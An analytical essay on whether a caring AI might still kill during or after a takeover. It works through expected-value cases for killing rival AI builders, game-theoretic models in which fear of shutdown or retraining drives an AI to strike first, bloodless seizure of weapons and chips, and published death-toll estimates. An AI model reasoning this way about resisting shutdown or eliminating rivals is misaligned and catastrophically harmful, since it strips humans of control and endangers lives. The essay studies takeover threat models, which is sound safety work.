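Caring about people can give an AI a reason to kill. Suppose a thousand people are building rival AIs, and there is a 1 percent chance that they will create one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 80,000 for each builder. If killing the builders would remove the whole danger, and nothing else the AI could do would reduce it, then killing them would save more lives in expectation than it took whenever the chance of disaster was above one in eight million.

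More care doesn't change this result, because it makes the builders' deaths and the other deaths count for more equally. Even an AI that wanted only to keep living people alive would face the same calculation.

The numbers become far larger if the AI also counts people who might live later. Bostrom calculates that, for a standard utilitarian, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. An AI that accepted this could justify spending centuries searching for hidden chips and building comfortable prisons. But it would also think that sparing a thousand lives didn't justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of escape.

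Bostrom contrasts this with a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist or will exist. Speed also matters on this view, because people now alive may die of old age before new technology can save them. About 60 million people die each year. If taking the builders' chips delayed a cure for ageing by a week, more than a million people who would otherwise have lived might die. Confining a thousand people probably wouldn't delay medical research that the AI does itself, but closing all the world's large data centres might.

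The obvious alternative to killing the builders is to take their chips. Suppose this removes 99 percent of the danger. The remaining chance of disaster is one in ten thousand, which means 800,000 expected deaths, or 800 for each builder. Killing the builders would not remove all of the remaining danger, because somebody else might find a hidden stock of chips and use the builders' notes. If it removed half, it would save 400 expected lives for each person killed.

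So taking the chips is not enough to make sparing the builders save more lives than killing them. If the AI also confined the builders, and this removed 99 percent of the remaining danger, the chance of disaster would fall to one in a million. If it then watched for unusual electricity use, and this removed nine tenths of what was left, the chance would fall to one in ten million. That is 800 expected deaths, fewer than the thousand builders, so sparing them would save more lives. This assumes that the measures fail independently. In practice they might fail together, because an ally who freed the builders might also have chips and a private generator.

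Taking the chips also makes it easier for the side effects of killing to outweigh its benefits. Once the chips are gone, killing the builders lowers the chance of disaster by only 0.005 percentage points. If news of the killings drove others to build in secret, and that raised the chance by the same amount, the AI would have killed a thousand people without making disaster any less likely. The AI would find it very hard to know which effect was larger.

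A commenter on Soares's post suggested that destroying all human technology might be easier than killing everyone, and that 8 billion people without technology could not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The commenter conceded that this might be as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to survive. Taking only the most advanced chips would avoid that, but it would leave more equipment for anyone determined to build a rival.

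The 1 percent estimate is suspect because the AI has a strong interest in getting rid of rivals and may therefore overestimate the danger they pose. It may also ignore the chance that a second AI would protect people from the first. If there were a 2 percent chance that the ruling AI would turn on humanity, and a rival could prevent that, killing the engineers building the rival might cause more deaths than it prevented. The engineers could make the same calculation about the AI, and they might have better evidence, since it has already taken power against people's wishes.

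### Whether it is right to kill people who have not attacked

Philosophers have discussed such killing mainly in connection with preventive war. Shue (2005) distinguishes this from pre-emption, which responds to an attack that is imminent or already on its way. A strike on builders who might finish a dangerous system next year would be preventive. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, notes that the United Nations Charter permits self-defence only if an armed attack occurs. He says this rule may have seemed reasonable because states have often been able to defend themselves after the first attack. An AI that expected a rival superintelligence might not be able to defend itself by then.

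In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan considers four possible justifications for killing someone intentionally. The person might deserve it or have consented to it, but neither is plausible for the targets of a preventive attack. A person can also be liable to attack, meaning they have lost their right against it through something they have done. Attacking them then does them no wrong, if the attack is necessary and proportionate. The fourth is necessity, which can justify killing people who have kept all their rights if doing so prevents something much worse.

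A person can be liable to be killed before beginning an attack. McMahan thinks that even someone who is seriously considering a murder could be liable, if this raised the victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10 percent and killing the would-be murderer now were the only way to prevent the murder. He adds that in practice there are usually other ways.

Most resisters would not be liable on this account. McMahan ties liability to a threat of *wrongful* harm, and people who fight back against an unjust aggressor do not threaten it wrongfully. If the AI took power unjustly, it could not claim self-defence against a pilot who bombed its data centres, let alone against a civilian who might join the resistance next year.

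Rival builders are a harder case, because their system might kill people who have wronged nobody. McMahan argues that soldiers on their bases in peacetime can be liable if they chose to join the army, knowing it might send them to fight unjustly, and would obey that order. Secondary-school students about to be conscripted are not liable, because they have not yet made any such choice. An engineer who merely knows how to train an advanced AI seems closer to the student, but one who has hidden chips in a cellar and plans to use them seems closer to the soldier.

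Good intentions would not necessarily protect the builders. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian after a freak event. She is not to blame, but he thinks the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to survive, because she chose an activity with a known risk of killing someone. Builders who knowingly take a 1 percent risk of killing everyone have chosen something far more dangerous. But the AI estimates a 99 percent chance that their system would not kill everyone, and McMahan doesn't think that soldiers who would never fight are liable to be killed.

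If the builders are not liable, the AI can justify killing them only by necessity. McMahan argues that an attacker who kills innocent people as a means to its end must save substantially more people than it kills, and must discount uncertain future harms. He concludes that only "near-apocalyptic" harms could justify preventive war in this way. Human extinction is such a harm, and the figure of 80 million expected deaths is already discounted for uncertainty, so on numbers alone the builders' case could be one of the rare exceptions. But killing them must also be necessary, and it is not if the AI can imprison them and take their chips at a tolerable risk.

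This suggests a ban with a limit. McMahan's *Pacifism and Moral Theory* describes a constraint that allows killing an innocent person only when this is needed to prevent a *vastly* worse outcome. Nozick asked whether one may break side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but he did not try to settle the question. Suppose the AI will kill innocent people only if this saves at least a thousand lives for each one it takes. If it has no alternative, it kills the builders, because this saves 80,000 lives for each one taken. Once it has taken their chips, killing them would save at most 800 lives for each one taken, so it spares them. An AI that only counted lives would spare them only once all three security measures were in place. The limit protects the builders only if the AI leaves future people out of the count, because a hoped-for future of 10³⁰ lives would exceed any such ratio.

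People whom the AI mistakes for builders would have less protection. McMahan describes a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers even though the soldiers have dressed a few hostages in their own uniforms. The pilot does not intend to kill the hostages, so the justification for the attack depends on how many innocent people will die and how important the attack is. An AI with an inaccurate way of identifying dangerous people could reason the same way about the 8 million harmless people it flagged. When deaths are a side effect, McMahan requires only that more people be saved than killed. If killing everyone flagged would prevent 80 million expected deaths, the killing would pass that part of McMahan's test by ten to one.

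Another approach is to judge a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it, as Luban does in *Preventive War* (2004). He argues that a general permission for preventive war would justify too many wars, so he defends a narrower one aimed at rogue states. It does not cover threats whose seriousness is unrelated to the target's deliberate actions. The builders train a new AI deliberately, but the disaster would be an accident, so even the narrower permission probably doesn't cover them.

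Luban's reasoning is strongest while the AI still has rivals who might adopt its rule. McMahan, citing Luban, warns that when states accept preventive war, they fear one another more, and each then has more reason to strike first. If people learned that an AI would kill to avert a 1 percent chance of disaster, anyone with a hidden stock of chips would have a reason to act before the AI found them.

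## How mutual fear could make a kind AI strike first

The AI can foresee that people with hidden chips may act before it finds them, which gives it a reason to act even sooner. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight and the AI cares about every person it fears.

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that could do that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

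Similarly, a kind AI might copy itself to data centres in ten countries, so that a fire or one nervous official couldn't end its work on cancer. People would notice that they could no longer switch it off. If they then wired every data centre with explosives, they would feel safer, and the AI might be in more danger than before it made the copies.

### Fear that feeds on itself

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may strike only because it fears the other is about to. Jervis compares this to a policeman in a dark alley who meets a suspect apparently holding a weapon. Both might prefer to walk away, but either could die waiting to see what the other will do.

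Even a small chance of real hostility can lead peaceful players to attack. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes a "Hobbesian trap" in which a few players would attack no matter what. The most nervous of the peaceful players attack because they fear those few, which gives calmer players more to fear, and under some assumptions everyone ends up attacking.

Suppose people think that 5 percent of the AIs they might be facing would attack in any case, and that one in ten of the officials who might be in charge would order a shutdown at that level of risk. The AI faces a 10 percent chance of being shut down. If that chance would lead another 15 percent of possible AIs, those that care least about people, to strike first, the risk to people rises to 20 percent, and some calmer officials would order a shutdown too. An AI that cares a great deal about people would be among the last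 to strike, but people can't tell that they are facing one.

Hobbes thought that the wicked were fewer than the righteous, but that people had to suspect everyone because they could not tell them apart. An AI that planned to kill people would also say it was kind, and would probably behave well until it was ready. Even good evidence about an AI's present motives would not show what it will want later, because it might change as it learns or as somebody retrains it. The AI couldn't be sure of people either. Jervis points out that governments can't bind their successors, so the next government could cancel any promise not to switch the AI off.

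The First World War is the standard historical example, though a disputed one. Baliga and Sjöström quote the view that each power mobilised because it feared a decisive first blow from its enemy. They also cite the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany wanted territory and trade. If historians with access to the archives can't agree on whether a government acted from fear or ambition, people in a crisis with an AI would probably find it very hard to tell.

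### When it pays to strike first

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those it would use to attack. Together, these two conditions give four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive moves look alike | Most dangerous: even a side that only wants safety may do best by striking | Fear remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
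| Defensive and offensive moves look different | Aggression can succeed, but preparations give warning | Safest |

An AI that runs in three known data centres is like a bomber parked on an open runway. People could destroy it in an afternoon, so it must use whatever power it has before they try. People may be just as vulnerable if the AI could disable their communications or release a virus without warning. Whichever side attacks first then has the advantage. Once the AI has thousands of well-hidden copies, an attack on it would probably fail, so it can safely wait. But the weeks when it is spreading those copies may be the most dangerous, because people can see that they are losing their chance to destroy it.

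The second condition is harder to meet. An AI that can design vaccines can probably design pathogens, and the cameras it would use to protect hospitals could also find the people who oppose it. Copies that keep it alive can also do research, persuade people and break into computers. Jervis thought that missile submarines came close to solving this problem for the nuclear powers, because they were hard to find and weren't much use for destroying other submarines. But a hidden copy of a capable AI can do far more than retaliate.

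Some measures would protect one side without threatening the other. People could stockpile vaccines and disconnect power stations from the internet. These steps would also limit the harm if people trusted the wrong AI, and Jervis argues that states which can survive being cheated have less need to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. A neutral country could protect the AI by storing an inactive copy and promising not to delete it. That might reassure an AI that mainly wanted to survive, but it would do little for one that wanted to cure diseases, because an inactive copy can't work on cures.

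### Why both sides should prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some division of the world that each prefers to fighting. Fear doesn't explain why they can't negotiate one. The political scientist James Fearon built an influential account of war around this puzzle in 1995. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies that account to AI.

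Goldstein considers only AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He excludes much stronger systems because, he says, models of strategic conflict don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. The engineers' AI, which controls several armies but could still lose, fits within these limits.

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* and the winner takes the rest. The AI wins with probability *p*, so it expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and people expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If the AI has a 50 percent chance of winning and the war destroys 20 percent of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

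Any split that gives each side at least 0.4 is at least as good for both as fighting, so the AI's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, its share can be anywhere from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the least that people would accept.) If the AI's chance of winning falls to 30 percent, the range becomes 0.24 to 0.44. Its width is always *d*, because the two sides together gain from peace exactly what war would destroy.

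An AI that cares about people will accept a wider range of shares. If it counts the deaths in a war as a loss of 0.1, it expects only 0.3 from fighting and will accept any share from 0.3 to 0.6. But if people know this, they can hold out for 0.7 for themselves, instead of 0.6. A kind AI that wants resources for its research may therefore prefer to seem more ruthless than it is, which makes its kindness even harder to verify.

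### Disagreement about who would win

The range of deals both sides would accept can disappear if they disagree about the odds. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and people put their own chance at 70 percent. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI wants at least 0.64 of the original total and people want at least 0.56. Those shares add up to 1.2, which is more than there is to divide. A deal would be possible only if the AI counted the deaths as a loss of at least 0.2.

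Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs. There has never been a war of this kind, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Biological weapons don't work on computer chips, and an AI might fight mainly over data and networks instead of territory. People may assume that AI will always be obedient and so put their own chance of winning at 100 percent. Both sides also have reasons to bluff.

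Baliga and Sjöström distinguish between hidden preferences and hidden strength. How much an AI cares about people is part of its preferences. If everyone knew that the AI had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, it would prefer a 60–40 split to war whether or not it was kind, so people could reach that deal without verifying its kindness. If neither side gained by striking first, nobody would have to enforce the deal either.

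Uncertainty about the AI's strength is a more serious obstacle. A strong AI needs a larger share to stay peaceful, so a weak AI has a reason to pretend to be strong. The only way to discourage this is to attach some risk of war to claiming strength. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that in this situation no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if both sides can sign a binding treaty.

This suggests that reliable tests of an AI's abilities might prevent more wars than reliable tests of its goals. Goldstein recommends better measurement, but it could backfire, because a test showing that the AI is weak today and improving quickly gives people a reason to attack now.

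### Promises that growing power undermines

A power shift can cause a war even when both sides know exactly what each side's odds of winning are. Goldstein expects AIs to improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to help improve other AIs. People would then be bargaining with an AI that would soon be able to demand better terms.

The same model can be extended to two years, with resources worth 1 in each year. A war in the first year would destroy 20 percent of the resources in both years, and the winner would get the rest. People would have a 70 percent chance of winning now, but only a 10 percent chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to them. If they wait, a war next year would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the AI could offer them 0.08 and they would have to take it. Even if the AI gave them everything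 this year, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.08 = 1.08, so they attack.

Both sides would do better if the AI gave people everything this year and a quarter of everything next year. People would get 1.25 instead of 1.12, and the AI would get 0.75 instead of the 0.48 it could expect from fighting now. But nobody could make the AI keep its word next year, which is what political scientists call a commitment problem.

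A kind AI might keep the promise because it wants people to do well. If people get everything in the first year, and an unkind AI would leave them only 0.08 in the second, peace is the better choice when they see at least a 24 percent chance that the AI is kind. If the AI keeps a tenth of the first year's resources, that chance has to be at least 82 percent. If it keeps a fifth, peace isn't the better choice even when people are certain that the AI is kind. A kind AI could therefore sometimes prevent a war by making very large concessions early on, if it were willing to delay its own projects.

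Some deals also change who would win a war. Goldstein's example is an off switch. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker, and people can then demand more. A switch for only half of the AI's data centres would still shift power roughly half as much. Slow shifts are less dangerous than sudden ones because the two sides have time to keep adjusting the terms. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties can often bargain their way through a continuous shift in power.

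### From human fear to an AI's attack

As the AI grows stronger, people foresee that they will be unable to resist it later, so they consider a preventive attack, shutting it down while they still can. The AI would normally prefer to wait, because it is getting stronger, but waiting only helps if people don't shut it down first. Once it believes that a shutdown is close, it has a reason to attack pre-emptively. People can follow this reasoning too, which gives them another reason to hurry.

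Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 60 percent chance of ending up in control if it attacks now. Waiting gives it a 90 percent chance if people leave it alone and a 20 percent chance if they attack. Let *q* be the chance that people attack. Waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.7*q*, and attacking is worth 0.6 − *w*, where *w* is the weight the AI gives to the deaths its attack would cause.

An AI that doesn't care about people attacks when *q* is above 43 percent. With a care weight of 0.1, it attacks only when *q* is above 57 percent, and with a care weight of 0.4 or more, it never attacks. So care helps, but much less if the AI could win by killing only the 5,000 engineers. With a care weight of one thousandth for all of humanity, the threshold would stay at 43 percent.

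The AI could also strike first without killing anyone, by cutting communications, locking people out of weapons systems and seizing chips. Suppose this has a 50 percent chance of success, and an attack that kills people has a 60 percent chance. An AI with a care weight above 0.1 would choose the bloodless attack, and would launch it once *q* rose above 57 percent. An AI with a complete ban on killing would do the same. Care can therefore change how an AI attacks without removing its reason to attack. People whose missiles are suddenly disabled may also fight back before they learn that the AI meant no harm.

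Mistakes make this worse. A power cut for routine maintenance might look to an AI like the start of a shutdown, just as a radar fault can look like a missile launch. Goldstein also warns that AIs may act so fast that people have to rush their decisions and make more errors.

### Keeping a war limited

Even if fighting starts, it doesn't have to become a war of extermination. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side does best if both hold back. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

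| | People fight a total war | People fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Let *q* now be the chance that people hold back. Restraint gives the AI 0.4*q*, and total war gives it 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*, so restraint is better only when *q* is above one half. People face the same calculation about the AI. Both sides hold back if each expects the other to, but if each expects an attack, they fight a total war that neither wanted.

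If the AI counts the extra deaths in a total war as a loss of 0.05, it holds back if the chance that people will hold back is more than one in four. If it counts them as a loss of more than 0.1, it holds back whatever people do. If people knew this, they would hold back too, since that would get them 0.4 rather than 0.3. But they can't see how much the AI cares. If they think there is only a 40 percent chance that it will hold back, they fight a total war against it, and the kind AI gets nothing.

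Care can also make the AI more likely to strike first. It may believe that many people will die without its protection, so that losing is worth −0.1 instead of 0. If it ignored the deaths it caused itself, it would then hold back only if it saw at least a two-in-three chance that people would hold back too. If it also counted those deaths as a loss of 0.05, the required chance would return to one half. An AI that believes people need its protection might therefore be no safer in a war than one that didn't care about them at all.

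Armies that want to limit a war need stopping points that both sides recognise without discussion, which Schelling called focal points. Rivers, coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons have all served as focal points. Goldstein argues that many of them depend on symmetry. Each army spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

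A kind AI has a reason to spare human cities even if it has no cities of its own to lose. It could publicly promise never to attack homes or hospitals, and visibly keep that promise. People might exploit this by putting their command posts in apartment blocks. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish in advance a list of the retaliation each attack would bring. For AI, the list might match each human city with a particular group of computers. This would create a limit where none existed, but a kind AI would probably regard losing a city as much worse than losing the computers.

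### Whether control provokes the war it should prevent

If fear of being shut down gives an AI a reason to attack, people's methods of controlling AI may add to the danger. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers have concentrated on AIs that pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways. He thinks they have neglected an AI that deliberately tries to eliminate humanity because it sees humans as a threat to its existence. He says that when each side can hurt the other, trying to control AI could cause the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent.

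With the earlier numbers, for example, *q* rises close to 100 percent if developers announce that they will retrain the AI next month, and almost any AI with a care weight below 0.4 will attack before then. But effective control also reduces the AI's chance of winning. If it lowered that chance from 60 percent to 15 percent, even an AI that was certain people would attack and didn't care about them at all would do better to wait. On these figures, control is most dangerous when developers announce it well in advance and the AI can easily defeat it.

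The main objection to Totschnig is that giving up control is only safe if the AI is kind or can be satisfied, and people don't know whether either is true. Jervis describes how Britain made the opposite mistake to starting a needless war when it treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. That policy might have worked well with a frightened but peaceful Germany, but instead it "helped destroy Europe". People who relaxed their control of a hostile AI to calm it might be unable to correct the mistake.

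Developers may be able to keep control while making losing less terrible for the AI. Jervis discusses a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argues that the guarantee would have made them more likely to stay, because nobody would have had to rush out before everyone else. Developers could similarly promise to preserve an AI they shut down and to continue its medical research. If the AI believed them, and the promise made losing control half as good for it as keeping control, a care weight of 0.2 rather than 0.4 would be enough to stop it from ever attacking. The promise wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care about people.

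### Rights for AI systems as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing what both sides stand to gain from peace. They start with people and a moderately powerful AI, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. In Goldstein's limited-war game, by contrast, trust alone would be enough for peace.

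A kind AI still faces this situation. If it counts the deaths it would cause as a loss of more than 1,000, it would rather lose than fight back. People still get 5,000 by shutting it down and only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they shut it down. That may be a good outcome for people. But an AI that cares a little less would fight, and people don't know which of the two they are facing.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. A simple legal right not to be switched off works only under some payoffs. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, it produces peace when a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, but no version of the right can work when the attack is worth 3,999. This is because people must give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves them with less than they would get by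 ignoring it.

One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce an agreement of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack. People would then have a reason not to switch off even an AI they didn't trust, because they would lose the later vaccines. Trade matters especially for a kind AI, because kindness changes only the AI's own payoffs, while trade also changes people's.

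There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people expected the other side to become vastly more capable within a few years.

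The most important objection to relying on trade for peace is that people may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could be better at every job and still gain by leaving some of them to people, because its time would be more valuable elsewhere. That may be true for a long while, but trade keeps the peace only if neither side can foresee when the trade will end. If the AI expected to stop needing people in ten years, it would have a reason to attack then, and people would have a reason to attack before it did.

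Their calculation also treats a distant trade as worth as much as an immediate one. They say a preference for earlier rewards would generally just mean more trades were necessary, but this is too optimistic. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, all future trades together would be worth only 3,000, so no number of them would outweigh an attack worth 5,000. That discount would be unrealistically steep for two sides that traded every minute, but quite mild if each trade were a one-year contract.

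Property could also make the AI more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström describe "Ethelred's trap", named after the English king who paid Danish raiders to leave, only for them to come back for more. Paying a rival is self-defeating if the money makes the rival stronger, and an AI that earns computing time by designing vaccines could use that time to improve itself. Baliga and Sjöström add that a series of short deals may still keep the peace if power grows smoothly with wealth and both sides keep their short-term promises.

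Even if trade worked between the AI and humanity as a whole, it might not protect the engineers with the hidden chips. The AI could kill them and go on trading with almost everyone else, whereas a rival AI would threaten those profits and everything else the first AI wanted. The engineers' best protection might be that the AI's other customers could refuse to keep doing business with it after it killed 5,000 people.

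## How many people an AI might kill while its power is contested

Refusing to cooperate with an AI can deter it only if it needs people's help. An AI still fighting for control probably needs people to repair its power stations and perhaps to fight on its side. But people could also still defeat it by firing missiles at its data centres, sabotaging its cables or completing a rival AI. As long as any of these might work, the AI could make itself safer by killing those who might try them.

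Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AIs to kill more people for this reason, but the pattern can't hold for the weakest. People are a serious threat to a system that has escaped onto a few rented servers, but it has few ways to kill them, and a failed attempt would unite the world against it. The table compares three positions using invented figures and again assumes that killing everyone takes the same resources as restraint.

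| The AI's position | Chance of losing control under restraint | Chance of losing control if it tries to kill everyone | Care weight needed to prevent the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few servers and no army | 60% | 85%, mostly because the attack fails | None |
| Several armies, but strong opponents | 20% | 8% | 0.12 |
| Overwhelming power | One in a billion | Slightly less | At most one billionth |

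The engineers' AI is in the middle row because it could carry out a massacre successfully but is too weak to be safe without one. An AI that went from a few servers to overwhelming power in a week would spend only days in this position. One that took five years would have many more occasions to kill, although people would also have more time to stop it.

### War between AI systems

An AI's most dangerous opponent may be another AI, and Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs as a group would gain almost nothing in the long run from growing a few days faster, but one AI that got a few days ahead of its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything.

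Suppose two equally strong AIs have industries that double in size every ten days, and each AI's chance of winning is proportional to the size of its industry. One of them pauses for a month to move people into shelters before its factories ruin the climate. The other's industry is then eight times as large, and the first AI's chance of winning has fallen from 50 percent to 11 percent. It would accept that loss only if its care weight were above 0.39. If the industries doubled only once a year, the same pause would lower its chance by about 1.4 percentage points, and a care weight of 0.02 would be enough.

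The pause might not even save anyone, because if the other AI keeps building, its factories will ruin the climate anyway. A kind AI may therefore decide to keep building too, and look after the survivors once it has won. The two AIs could agree to pause together, which would leave them with equal chances of winning, but either could then raise its own chance to 89 percent by secretly continuing to build. So one ruthless AI could make several kinder ones behave much as it does.

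Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano does. A long war is easier to imagine if several companies' systems stay close in ability, since a system that suddenly pulled far ahead might win before anyone's factories had done any damage.

Having many AIs could also raise the death toll without a war between them. Greenblatt points out that even if most rogue AIs would gain nothing from mass deaths, one of them might gain from a pandemic. If each of ten rogue AIs had an independent 5 percent chance of being in that position, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one was. One reader of his notes thought the leading AI's power mattered more than the number of AIs. Another argued that an AI that fears someone else's coup will settle for a riskier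 plan of its own, and that this applies even to obedient AIs if their human masters are competing with each other.

Some of these attempts would fail and still kill many people. Greenblatt concludes from this that measures against early attempts could save lives even if an AI took over later.

### Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates

Greenblatt has estimated the deaths, assuming misaligned AIs take over. He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. The figures below include the deaths from industry and from AIs that want people dead, because his total depends on them.

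| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Taking and keeping power, if industry has not already caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The averages for separate causes don't add up to the total, partly because each person can die only once. Greenblatt gets the total by combining a 25 percent chance of extinction with a 75 percent chance that some people survive, in which case about 35 percent of people die.

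The third row matters most for the engineers. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost no one. His figure of a quarter of humanity, or two billion people, is an average over the possible outcomes rather than a predicted death toll. Of the 25 percentage points, 5 come from extinction and the other 20 from outcomes with survivors.

Christiano's similar-sounding figure is the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, not the average share of humanity killed. He puts that chance nearer 50 percent than 99 percent. The average would be about 12 percent of humanity if two billion people died in half of all takeovers and hardly anyone died in the rest, and 50 percent if everyone died in that half.

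John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, gave a much higher average of about 89 percent. He estimated a 29 percent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it will kill between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it will kill fewer than 1 percent.

Those three chances cover all futures, including the ones without a takeover. Levin didn't show how he got from them to 89 percent, but the figure fits them if takeovers happen only in the 37 percent of futures with more deaths, and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average. That would mean almost no takeover is bloodless. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers in which hardly anyone died, his average would fall to about 70 percent.

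He expects either few people to die or nearly everyone, partly by analogy with airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. But an AI can choose its targets, while nobody chooses how many passengers die in a crash. The analogy works better for a virus, because an AI might be unable to stop it once half of humanity was dead.

Levin also argues that societies absorb damage until their defences fail, after which deaths rise steeply. In a pandemic, for example, deaths could rise more than tenfold once drug factories closed and patients overwhelmed the hospitals. This is a serious problem for an AI that cares about people and hopes to disarm them without bloodshed. If it cut off a country's electricity to stop a missile launch, it might kill far more people than the missile would have.

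Neither estimate is specifically about AIs that care about people. Greenblatt's 25 percent is an average over AIs that care a great deal about people and AIs that don't care at all. If the 30 percent of AIs that he thinks might care strongly killed nobody for security, the others would have to kill about 36 percent of people on average for the overall figure to be 25 percent. However, his threshold for strong care is so low that some of the AIs that meet it would probably kill too.

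All of these numbers are judgments, since nobody has observed an AI takeover. One reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that anyone knows enough to give a number. Levin and Greenblatt both think the difference between their figures should hardly change what people do, because either would be a catastrophe.

### Whether mass killing would help a takeover

The main argument for expecting many deaths, made by one reader, is that a virus would make the rest of a takeover simpler. The reader thought this applied to almost any AI that still had to worry about humanity. On this view, only an AI that gained power extremely fast could safely leave people alive, and the reader noted that Greenblatt considers such a sudden rise unlikely.

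Greenblatt replied that an AI might do better to build up its power slowly. He argued that killing huge numbers of people early would make the outcome less predictable and provoke a stronger response, and that by the time the AI could do it safely, it would gain little. His example was *AI 2027*, a scenario written by forecasters, in which killing people at the end makes almost no difference to the AI's chances. A scenario can only show that such a sequence of events makes sense. This one also depends on people staying calm while the AI gains power. If they discovered its plan halfway through, waiting might no longer be safe for the AI.

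Nuclear weapons could give an AI a quicker way to cause mass deaths. Another reader suggested that it might start a nuclear war by faking messages between governments, then rebuild with a few robots and factories. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people, with under a billion dying initially. The reader accepted that his information about nuclear winter was out of date. He was also unsure how well robots would survive the electromagnetic pulses, which is a large gap in the plan because the AI would need robots to rebuild.

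Greenblatt asked whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30 percent. If a virus killed people at random, 3,500 of 5,000 engineers would survive at 30 percent and 500 at 90 percent. Even 500 might be enough to build a rival if they could find each other and had working chip factories and reliable electricity. But they probably wouldn't have these after even 30 percent of the population had died. In that case, most of the AI's gain would come from the collapse of industry, which it could cause in other ways, and it might need that industry itself.

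### How bloody coups are

Greenblatt is moderately persuaded by a comparison with coups, which he describes as surprisingly bloodless, and his estimate of deaths from the takeover would probably be higher without it. Some evidence supports that description. In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) collected data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that people died in just under half of them.

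These counts can miss much of the killing that follows a coup. The *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) describes a different dataset, which counts people who die during a coup or as a direct result of it, including executed leaders and plotters. A coup in which no one died could therefore be recorded as bloodless even if the new regime murdered its critics over the next ten years. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in a 1971 coup, and by most estimates his regime went on to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

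The definition of a coup matters even more. Marshall and Marshall include only seizures of power by a faction within a country's ruling or political elite. They list rebel victories and foreign invasions separately, so the Khmer Rouge's capture of Cambodia in 1975 does not count as a coup. Roughly a fifth of Cambodians died under the government that followed, many from hunger and overwork. That share is a little below the quarter of humanity that Greenblatt expects an AI to kill, on average, in taking and keeping power.

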